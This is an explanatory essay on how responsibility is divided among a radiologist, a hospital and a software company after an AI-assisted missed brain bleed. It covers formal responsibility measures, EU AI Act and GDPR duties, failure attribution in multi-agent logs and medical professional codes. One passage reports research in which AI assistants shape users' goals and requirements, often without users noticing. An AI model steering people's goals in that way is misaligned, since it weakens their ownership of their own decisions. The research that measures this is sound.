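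A person can also score low despite having the power to act differently. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where an alarm indicates that a milk tank is empty and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. The alarm is correct 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels, and a ruined tank of milk costs 5,040. Because the alarm is so reliable, obeying it every time is cheaper than climbing up to look, even for an operator who suspects a mistake. An operator who always obeys scores zero, despite being able to check the tank.

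The researchers then described a hypothetical incident to five people at the dairy. An operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier, was out of the room. Most of the five, including the managers, held the operator fully responsible. The dairy's actual shift supervisor did so because the operator could have called to ask.

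He had a point, because the calculation compares flushing the tank with a 15-minute inspection and leaves out the phone call. On the dairy's figures, an operator who suspects a false alarm risks about 11 shekels on average by flushing, so calling would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. The zero was correct for the two options that whoever built the model chose to include.

### Scoring a single event

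Entropy describes a pattern across many scans, but a tribunal investigating the missed bleed has only one to consider. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other estimates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew.

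In one example, a warning system raises an alarm that, taken alone, implies a 72 per cent chance of a real problem. The person has seen other evidence that, taken alone, would put the chance at 1 per cent. Combining the evidence correctly gives 8 per cent. This is much closer to the person's estimate than to the system's, so the formula attributes 79 per cent of the information to the person. The person ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. The decision still gets full marks for reasonableness, because ignoring the alarm was the better choice given the evidence available at the time.

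Separating a bad decision from bad luck in this way is useful to a tribunal, but the reasonableness score is flawed because it depends on the units used for costs and benefits. In one close case that Douer and Meyer describe, the slightly worse of two actions scores 78 per cent. Counting in dimes instead of dollars would multiply every cost and benefit by ten, and the same action would then score below 10 per cent.

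Another approach measures how close a party came to making the difference. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man at the same time. Any of the three wounds could have killed him. By the usual test of a cause, no single marksman caused the death, because the other two shots would have killed the man anyway.

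Chockler and Halpern's solution, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), is to define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. Two of the marksmen would have had to hold fire before the third's shot became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/3. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be used as shares of a damages bill.

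The formula depends on the number of changes, not their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a person with one vote who sides with someone who controls 1,000. If the larger voter can split those votes, a single change can make the one vote decisive, so the person who cast it still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the hospital, retraining the software and asking the radiologist to look for ten more seconds would each count as one change.

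*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a party is responsible only if they had an action that was guaranteed to prevent the outcome, whatever everyone else did. The radiologist always had such an action, since she could have written "bleeding" in the report regardless of the software, but the company did not, because she could have ignored a flag. The definition puts the hospital's rule about signatures in mathematical form and has the same weakness, since the radiologist can be sure of never missing a bleed only if she reports one on every scan.

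### Dividing the missed bleed

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a fixed total among the parties. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) adapt it to harm that depends partly on chance. They start from a case where every party does its best to prevent the harm. They then switch the parties one at a time to what they actually did, and note how much each switch raises the probability of harm. A party's share is the average increase from its switch over every possible order of switching.

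In one example, two self-driving vehicles meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping and the second a 40 per cent chance. The first vehicle's share of the responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. Both behaved the same way, but the first gets the larger share because it was better able to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither vehicle because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

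To apply this to the missed bleed, suppose the company sold the software with a standard setting instead of a sensitive one, and the radiologist read the scan quickly instead of carefully. Both could have chosen otherwise. The probabilities below of missing the bleed are invented.

| | Careful reading | Quick reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive setting | 5% | 20% |
| Standard setting | 10% | 60% |

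If we switch the radiologist to quick reading first, the risk rises from 5 to 20 per cent, or 15 points. If we switch the company first, switching her then raises it from 10 to 60 per cent, or 50 points. Her share is the average of the two increases, 32.5 points. The company's switch adds 5 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 22.5. The two shares add up to the 55 points by which their choices together raised the risk.

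The shares change if the model also includes the manager who drew up the night rota. If a careful reading requires both that the radiologist is willing to take her time and that the manager provides enough staff, the three parties can be ordered in six ways. The radiologist's share falls from 32.5 points to 13.3, the manager's is also 13.3, and the company's rises to 28.3, although nobody's conduct has changed and the total is the same. The company would do better in front of a tribunal if the manager were left out of the model. The hospital would do better if the manager were included, because its two employees' combined share would be 26.7 points instead of 32.5.

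Mu and Najib's method makes people state their assumptions. The parties would have to argue openly about whether the manager belongs in the model and how likely a careful reader was to see the bleed. Mu and Najib do not present their method as a definitive account of responsibility, and they leave moral responsibility aside.

### What each party should have known

These calculations ignore whether a party could have known that its choice was dangerous. Chockler and Halpern deal with this through a separate "degree of blame", which is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, his degree of blame is zero. But a lawyer could argue that he should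 have known, because the danger was well documented, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. If we calculate with the knowledge he ought to have had, his degree of blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and the court has to choose between them.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) build such a standard into a model of people working with AI. They object that Shapley values can give more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. In their model, the AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise asks a human. They compare each error with what a human working alone would have done.

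- If the human alone would have got the case right, the error is avoidable. Responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the mechanism for requesting help.
- If the human alone would also have got it wrong, the error is inevitable. The human is responsible if the AI asked for help. Otherwise, responsibility again falls on the AI and the designer.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the designer responsible for an error that the human would have made anyway, because they think a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help would reduce the risk. This is a rule about how the system should behave, since by their definition asking would not have changed the result.

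A test of the model used a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weaker program as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. There were 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The AI asked for help in only 2 of the inevitable cases, so the "doctor" was responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. Because the doctor was a program, the result illustrates the method but does not show how responsibility for errors is split between real doctors and software.

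The model is hard to apply to the missed bleed because the radiologist reads every scan whether or not the software flags it. If the lack of a flag counts as the software not asking for help, she bears no responsibility under the model, even though she looked at the images and missed the bleed. If the hospital's instruction to read every scan counts as a standing request for help, she is responsible if she would have missed the bleed without the software, but not if the lack of a flag misled her into overlooking something she would otherwise have seen. Anyone applying the model therefore has to decide first what duty the instruction gave her.

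Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also leave out sequences of decisions, where one choice affects the next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) addresses these, using the example of an AI and a clinician treating a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper estimates how a different early treatment would have changed the outcome, accounting for how the AI and the clinician might then have acted differently.

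### What no formula settles

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that tracing a contribution cannot show whether it was legitimate or who is responsible if it leads to harm. Even a complete record of who influenced what would therefore leave the main dispute open. Contributions can also depend on one another. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) describes how, in mathematics, a person may reduce a problem to a form in which an AI can prove an intermediate result, which then lets the person finish the proof. A percentage split has no stable meaning in such a case unless it specifies what is being measured, such as time or the amount of text. The paper recommends describing what each party did instead of assigning percentages.

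The same advice would suit the tribunal. It can use the formulas to help test particular claims, such as the company's claim that its setting made little difference, but not to establish what each party ought to have done. The marksmen at the siege caused a death, but the inquest found that they had fired lawfully because they were defending themselves or others. In the hospital case, someone has to decide how long a radiologist should spend on a scan at night, and how many false alarms the company should have accepted to catch more bleeds. If the hospital had set a minimum reading time beforehand, the tribunal could check whether the radiologist met it and whether the rota allowed her to. Without one, the tribunal, already knowing that there was a bleed, must decide what a careful radiologist would have done.

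## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

A tribunal can check whether the radiologist spent long enough on the scan only if the hospital recorded when she opened it and when she signed the report. Most of the other disputes in the case also depend on details that nobody will remember accurately months later.

### What the record must hold

The table lists what a usable record would contain and which question about the missed bleed each item helps to answer. The last row applies to a different version of the case, in which the software flagged the scan but the radiologist still reported no bleeding.

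| Item | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Software version and settings | Did an update by the company, or a change of settings by the hospital, cause the miss? |
| Input: the images as the software received them | Was the scan itself poor, for example because the technician used thick slices? |
| The software's output | Did the software detect nothing, or did it detect something too faint to flag? |
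| What the radiologist saw, and when | Did she know that there was no flag before she read the scan, and how long did she look? |
| Her own view before she saw the output | Did the missing flag change her mind? |
| Her final report | What did she sign, and at what time? |
| Her reason for overriding the software | Did she consider the flag and reject it, or overlook it? |

The log has to include more of the software's output than "no flag". Suppose the software scores each scan from 0 to 100 and flags everything above 50. If the man's scan scored 48, whoever set the threshold has to explain why it was so high. If it scored 3, no reasonable threshold would have caught it, and the company has to explain how it tested the software on bleeds of this kind. If the log records only "no flag", reviewers can't tell which of these happened.

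The radiologist's opinion before she saw the software's output is the hardest item to get. The hospital would have to hide the output until she had entered it, which takes time and defeats the purpose of software that moves urgent scans up the queue. The hospital could instead do this for a random sample of scans. The sample would show how often she changes her mind after seeing the output, though it probably wouldn't include the man's scan. If it did, and she had first written "possible bleed" and then deleted it after seeing the output, the likely explanation would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If she had written "no bleeding" from the start, the software did not mislead her.

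Asking for reasons can also distort decisions. A form that asks for a reason only after an override would add to the pressure to agree with the AI, which the recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study described. The hospital could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a sample of cases where the radiologist agreed.

### The logging duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires part of such a record for high-risk systems, which are subject to stricter rules because they are used in areas such as hiring or credit. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Here the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

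Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any of these logs that are under its control, normally for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which must also monitor the system. After a postponement, the logging duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The brain-scan software, as a medical device, would probably belong to the second group. Six months is short for a medical dispute, since a patient may not learn until much later that a scan showed a bleed.

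Article 12 mostly leaves the contents of the log open. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) observes that the law specifies no data format, so each engineer works one out from the legal text. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which proposes automated compliance checks, lists the system's identity, the time, the input, the output and the operator's identity as mandatory fields, although Article 12 does not name them for most systems. A European standard on logging was still in draft in August 2026.

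Researchers disagree about whether the log must also cover what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people work with AI, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. It would also record who held authority at each point, when someone checked the system and who owned the final decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads Article 12 more narrowly, as having three purposes that all concern the system: identifying risks and major changes, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring by the deployer.

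The narrower reading fits the text better. Lawmakers required the names of the people who verified a result for only one kind of system, which suggests they did not mean to require them for other kinds. A hospital could therefore probably comply with Article 12 without recording what the radiologist saw. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a firmer basis for fuller records in Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand the system, intervene in its operation and override it. A hospital with a bare log would struggle to prove that its radiologist could do these things on the night in question.

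### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also lets people demand an explanation of a decision that affects them significantly and, in their view, harmfully. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the listed high-risk areas, including credit, so a customer whose bank refused her a loan could use it. It does not cover regulated products, so the man with the missed bleed probably could not use it unless the software counted as an emergency triage system, which is on the list.

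The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A bank cannot avoid this duty just by having an employee confirm each result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, summarised by Mondaq, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Records of how often the bank's staff depart from the score would help settle whether the bank draws strongly on it.

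In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city authority enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although it had given her no further information. When the customer sued again, a court-appointed expert recommended disclosing the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding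 year, so that she could check her result.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her just the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. The loan officers in Lee and colleagues' study needed the same information for their customers. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

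The words "actually applied" make this right depend on good records. A general description of how credit scores work would not satisfy it, so the company has to know which data and which version of its method produced this customer's score.

### When someone else holds the evidence

In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet held the calculation behind the refusal. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies typically connect their own software to an AI service run by someone else. Their logs often record the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds, or documents the service retrieved. The supplier may also update the model without the user noticing, so a system tested in spring can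 behave differently in autumn.

If the brain-scan software runs on the company's servers, the hospital may also be unable to say which version read the man's scan, even if it complies with Article 26, which covers only logs under its control. Article 21 lets authorities demand only the logs that the provider controls, and a court may order disclosure in a claim for damages, but neither helps the hospital find the fault before the next night shift. The purchasing committee could solve most of this by requiring the company to send the version, the score and the threshold with every result.

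### Tracing failures through chains of agents

Evidence becomes more scattered when AI agents delegate to one another, as in the hospital's appointment chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log captures the whole decision in such cases. The AI Act offers little help. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the Act treats such a pipeline as one system with one provider and one deployer.

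Finding the fault is slow even with a complete log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a benchmark called Who&When. For each failure, experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one example, the decisive mistake came at step 16, when an agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in a table of rankings that another agent had retrieved at step 12. At step 19 the system reported that two rankings shared five films instead of six. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 cases and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. Language models given the logs named the right agent in at most 53.5 per cent of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2 per cent.

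Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace how each suspected error spread. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and gives the model details only of the steps connected to it. Its second test, LongRCA, uses logs that average 156 steps, compared with about 9 for the shorter group in Who&When and 52 for the longer group.

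| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text sample | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The high scores in the last row come from an artificial test. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs where that error caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many real failures have several defensible explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer makes the models look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues made the test on Who&When easier by giving the model the correct answer to the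 original task, which an investigator may not have. Without that answer, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found the right step in 50.0 per cent of the shorter logs and 32.8 per cent of the longer ones.

Using a newer model is not enough to remove the difficulty. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several 2026 models to find the mistake. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 per cent of the longer logs, but no model found the right step in more than 39 per cent of them.

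Diagnoses this accurate are already useful for repairs. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a system that learns from past runs, the system's accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. A tribunal should treat these diagnoses only as leads, because it may punish the wrong party if it relies on a wrong one, whereas an engineer who does so loses only some time.

More complete records make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, compared logs that held only the agents' outputs with complete ones that also held their inputs and the system's configuration. Accuracy in identifying the step rose from 17 to 30 per cent with the complete logs, and to 33 per cent when the investigating program could also rerun the system from a suspect step. The hospital could likewise keep old versions of its software,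 so that someone can run the man's scan through the version that missed the bleed.

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive mistake differently. If a later agent had the job of catching an error and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. Given the same record of the missed-bleed case, the failure would be attributed to the software under the Who&When definition, assuming that a flag would have made the radiologist look again, but to the radiologist under Chen and colleagues' definition, because her job was to check. Their definition suits engineers who want to know which safeguard failed, but a tribunal that adopted it without asking how much time the radiologist had could make her a moral crumple zone.

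### Who shaped the goal

Logs of conversations with AI raise another difficulty, because the AI may influence a person's goals as well as how they pursue them. Suppose the hospital manager writes the rules for the night shift with a chatbot. The manager asks for "a safe procedure", the chatbot suggests a two-minute minimum for each scan, and the manager keeps it. The manager chose the goal, but the chatbot suggested the rule that matters most to the tribunal.

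*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for tracing such influence. It breaks each goal into requirements small enough to check separately, like the two-minute minimum. A language model then identifies which remarks created or changed each requirement. It also looks for indirect influence, such as a question from the AI that leads the person to add a requirement. In manual checks of samples, the tool's steps were more than 90 per cent accurate.

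In 638 real conversations, the AI did 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and almost all of the execution. It had a larger share in shaping detailed requirements than overall aims. Vague instructions increase that share. In simulations where one model played the user, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent when the simulated user could give underspecified instructions.

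People often fail to notice this influence. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI and then saw CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. They lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine said the tool showed them something they had missed. The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the screen may have swayed the participants.

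Two graduate students used the tool to assess the conversations that students had with an AI while doing an assignment. They identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but they had to judge for themselves how the AI's influence should affect the grade. For one student's work, one grader gave a 0 and the other kept the original 100.

A better tool would not have resolved the graders' disagreement, because they needed a rule about how much help the assignment allowed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that tracing can show influence but never legitimacy or responsibility. A trace also cannot show whether a person has made a judgment their own. If one scientist reviewing a paper checks an AI's criticism and can defend it, while another submits the same criticism without understanding it, their logs could look almost identical.

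The position paper also warns that detailed records can lead workers to hide their use of AI. Workers who expect to lose credit for using it have reason to switch to private tools that their employer does not log. The paper therefore proposes recording less and choosing carefully when to record. At a "judgment ownership checkpoint", a person must be able to explain a particular decision, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting it. For the radiologist, the natural checkpoint is when she signs the report. A confirmation box would add little, since she could tick it as quickly as she signs. The hospital would learn more by occasionally asking her to explain a recent report to a colleague who has the scan and the log.

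## What the law and professional ethics require before a decision is made

Records can show what the radiologist did on the night of the missed bleed, but a tribunal also needs to know what she, the hospital and the company were each supposed to do. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the makers and users of high-risk systems, and EU privacy law restricts decisions that software makes alone. California, the British financial regulators and the US Department of Defense each have a different rule about where a person must be involved. Doctors also answer to professional codes, which in some respects require more than the law does.

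### How the AI Act divides human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product, such as a warning on thick-slice scans. It can specify others for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading for patients on blood thinners.

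Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, similarly describes the provider as responsible for the tools of oversight and the deployer as responsible for the people who use them.

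Under these rules, the company could not rely on its instruction to "read every scan" as its only safeguard. It would also have to give the radiologist a way to understand which bleeds the software tends to miss. The hospital would be bound by the same instruction, and could hardly claim to follow it if the night rota left no time to read every scan. Neither article places a duty on the radiologist. An inquiry under the AI Act would therefore start with the company and the hospital, whereas one under the hospital's own rule about signatures would start with her.

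The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in those areas.

### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before they first use a system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect and what harm it could do them. It must also set out how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority that supervises the market and update the assessment when circumstances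 change.

This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants would have to work out in advance who could correct a score distorted by medical bills. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants would normally not need an assessment, even though hiring is a high-risk area. The hospital would not need one for its scan software either, because Article 27 excludes systems that are classed as high-risk on the grounds that they are regulated products.

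A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. This saves work, but the provider cannot know how many people a particular bank will assign to review refusals. Since July 2026, deployers may also include relevant parts of the data protection assessment that privacy law already requires. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes the decision to keep Article 27 but worries that this shortcut could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. The assessment could then miss other harms, such as a bank wrongly refusing a customer a loan even though it stored her data properly.

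### When the duties begin

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Under the amended Article 113, they start on the same dates as the logging duties, which are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are regulated products or part of one.

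Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the company sold its scan software before August 2028, a private hospital could keep using it without these duties as long as the design did not change significantly. The company therefore has some reason to avoid redesigning an old product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

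Lawmakers might also remove the scan software from the scheme altogether. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework instead. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then stop applying directly to such devices. The July 2026 regulation made this kind of change only for machinery. If lawmakers extend it to medical devices, the hospital's duty to give its overseers authority and support could end unless the new device rules include an equivalent.

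The July regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support this. Lawmakers did not change the stricter wording of Article 26, so people who oversee high-risk systems will still need to be adequately trained.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies and isn't limited to high-risk systems, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where Article 22 applies,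 a customer whose bankruptcy came from medical bills, like those in Lee and colleagues' study, could insist on explaining this to a person.

Because of the word "solely", an organization might try to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm every result. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

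The SCHUFA case raised a harder version of the problem because the human worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

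The German court hearing her case saw that if SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it would not owe her a detailed explanation. The lender could not give her one either, because it did not have the information.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating such an influential score as the decision itself. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, quotes the most important finding, that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the agency, as well as the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22. The ruling moves responsibility towards the party that controls the calculation, the opposite of what happens in a moral crumple zone.

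Under the ruling, the score's influence on the decision matters more than whether a bank clerk was involved. Refusal rates alone cannot prove influence because, like Douer and Meyer's entropy score, they do not distinguish clerks who decide carefully from clerks who copy the score. To prove that its staff decide, a bank would have to show what else they considered and how often it changed the result. The ruling probably doesn't help the man whose bleed was missed, since the radiologist examined his scan herself.

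The Commission's proposed reform of the GDPR would change Article 22 to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the changes to Article 22. On 21 October, the Council announced its agreed position on the wider reform in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The final text depends on negotiations with the Parliament.

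### Insurance, banking and weapons

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change treatment on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. The California law covers only health plans that the state regulates, so it leaves out the plans of the many large employers that pay for their staff's care directly.

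British financial regulation instead makes a senior person responsible for a whole area of the business. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and extended to most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager, but it must prove that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The regime has no separate post for AI, so responsibility for AI falls to whoever runs the area concerned. The regime remains in force, though the Treasury and the regulators proposed in July 2025 to reduce its administrative burden.

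In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterwards. Under the regime, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. He had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier adequately, including by checking that the supplier was ready to run the platform. The case didn't involve AI, but a hospital manager who accepted a software company's assurances without testing them would be in a similar position.

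The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate the weapons. Commanders can exercise this judgment when they choose where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, so a person need not approve each attack. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, but certain types are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Because it is a policy and not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

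The timing differs for practical reasons. An insurer can usually wait for a doctor to read a file, while a weapon that intercepts missiles may have only seconds. The hospital falls in between because a radiologist can read each scan, but only the manager and the purchasing committee can change the conditions under which she reads it. A rule that applies only when she signs would not cover the manager or the committee.

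### What professional codes add

Medical bodies broadly agree that clinicians remain answerable when they use AI. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with it. In 2019, European and North American professional societies went further in a joint statement on the ethics of AI in radiology, which assigns ultimate responsibility to the "human designers and operators" of AI. On that view, the engineers who set the software's threshold share ethical responsibility with the radiologist, even if no law requires them to answer to the patient.

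American Medical Association policy says that if someone requires the use of an AI system and this prevents others from reducing the risk of harm, whoever imposed the requirement should bear the liability. Under this policy, a hospital that made its radiologists read scans in the order set by the software could not blame them for the delay to a scan at the bottom of the queue. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in this position, but the position also follows from the principle that responsibility should match control.

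The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) recommends a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system during its development and use, with points of human supervision at both stages. The guidance also discusses collective responsibility, under which everyone involved in developing and deploying a system is responsible, whatever their intentions or control over the outcome. This would help a patient who cannot find out who was at fault, but it would be an unfair basis for blaming the radiologist, because it disregards how much she could have done.

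In the missed-bleed case, professional ethics would require more than the AI Act. A doctor's duties already apply, cover any software regardless of its risk category or date of sale, and fall on the doctor personally. British doctors must report it when poor systems or a lack of resources put patients at risk, so a radiologist who knows that the night queue is unsafe has a duty to say so before anyone is hurt. They must also tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care, so a British doctor would owe the man an honest account of the missed bleed even though he probably has no right to an explanation under the AI Act.

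Professional codes have less power over people outside the profession. The General Medical Council can stop a doctor from practising, but it has no such power over a software engineer or a hospital manager who is not a doctor. If the medical profession enforces the doctor's part of a shared responsibility and nobody enforces the rest, the doctor may end up answering for all of it.

### Does a required reviewer really review?

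Critics object that human review can become a formality that makes a bad system look safe. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. The doctors used a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine services. Because the refusals were already issued under a doctor's name, a rule requiring only a doctor's approval would not have prevented them.

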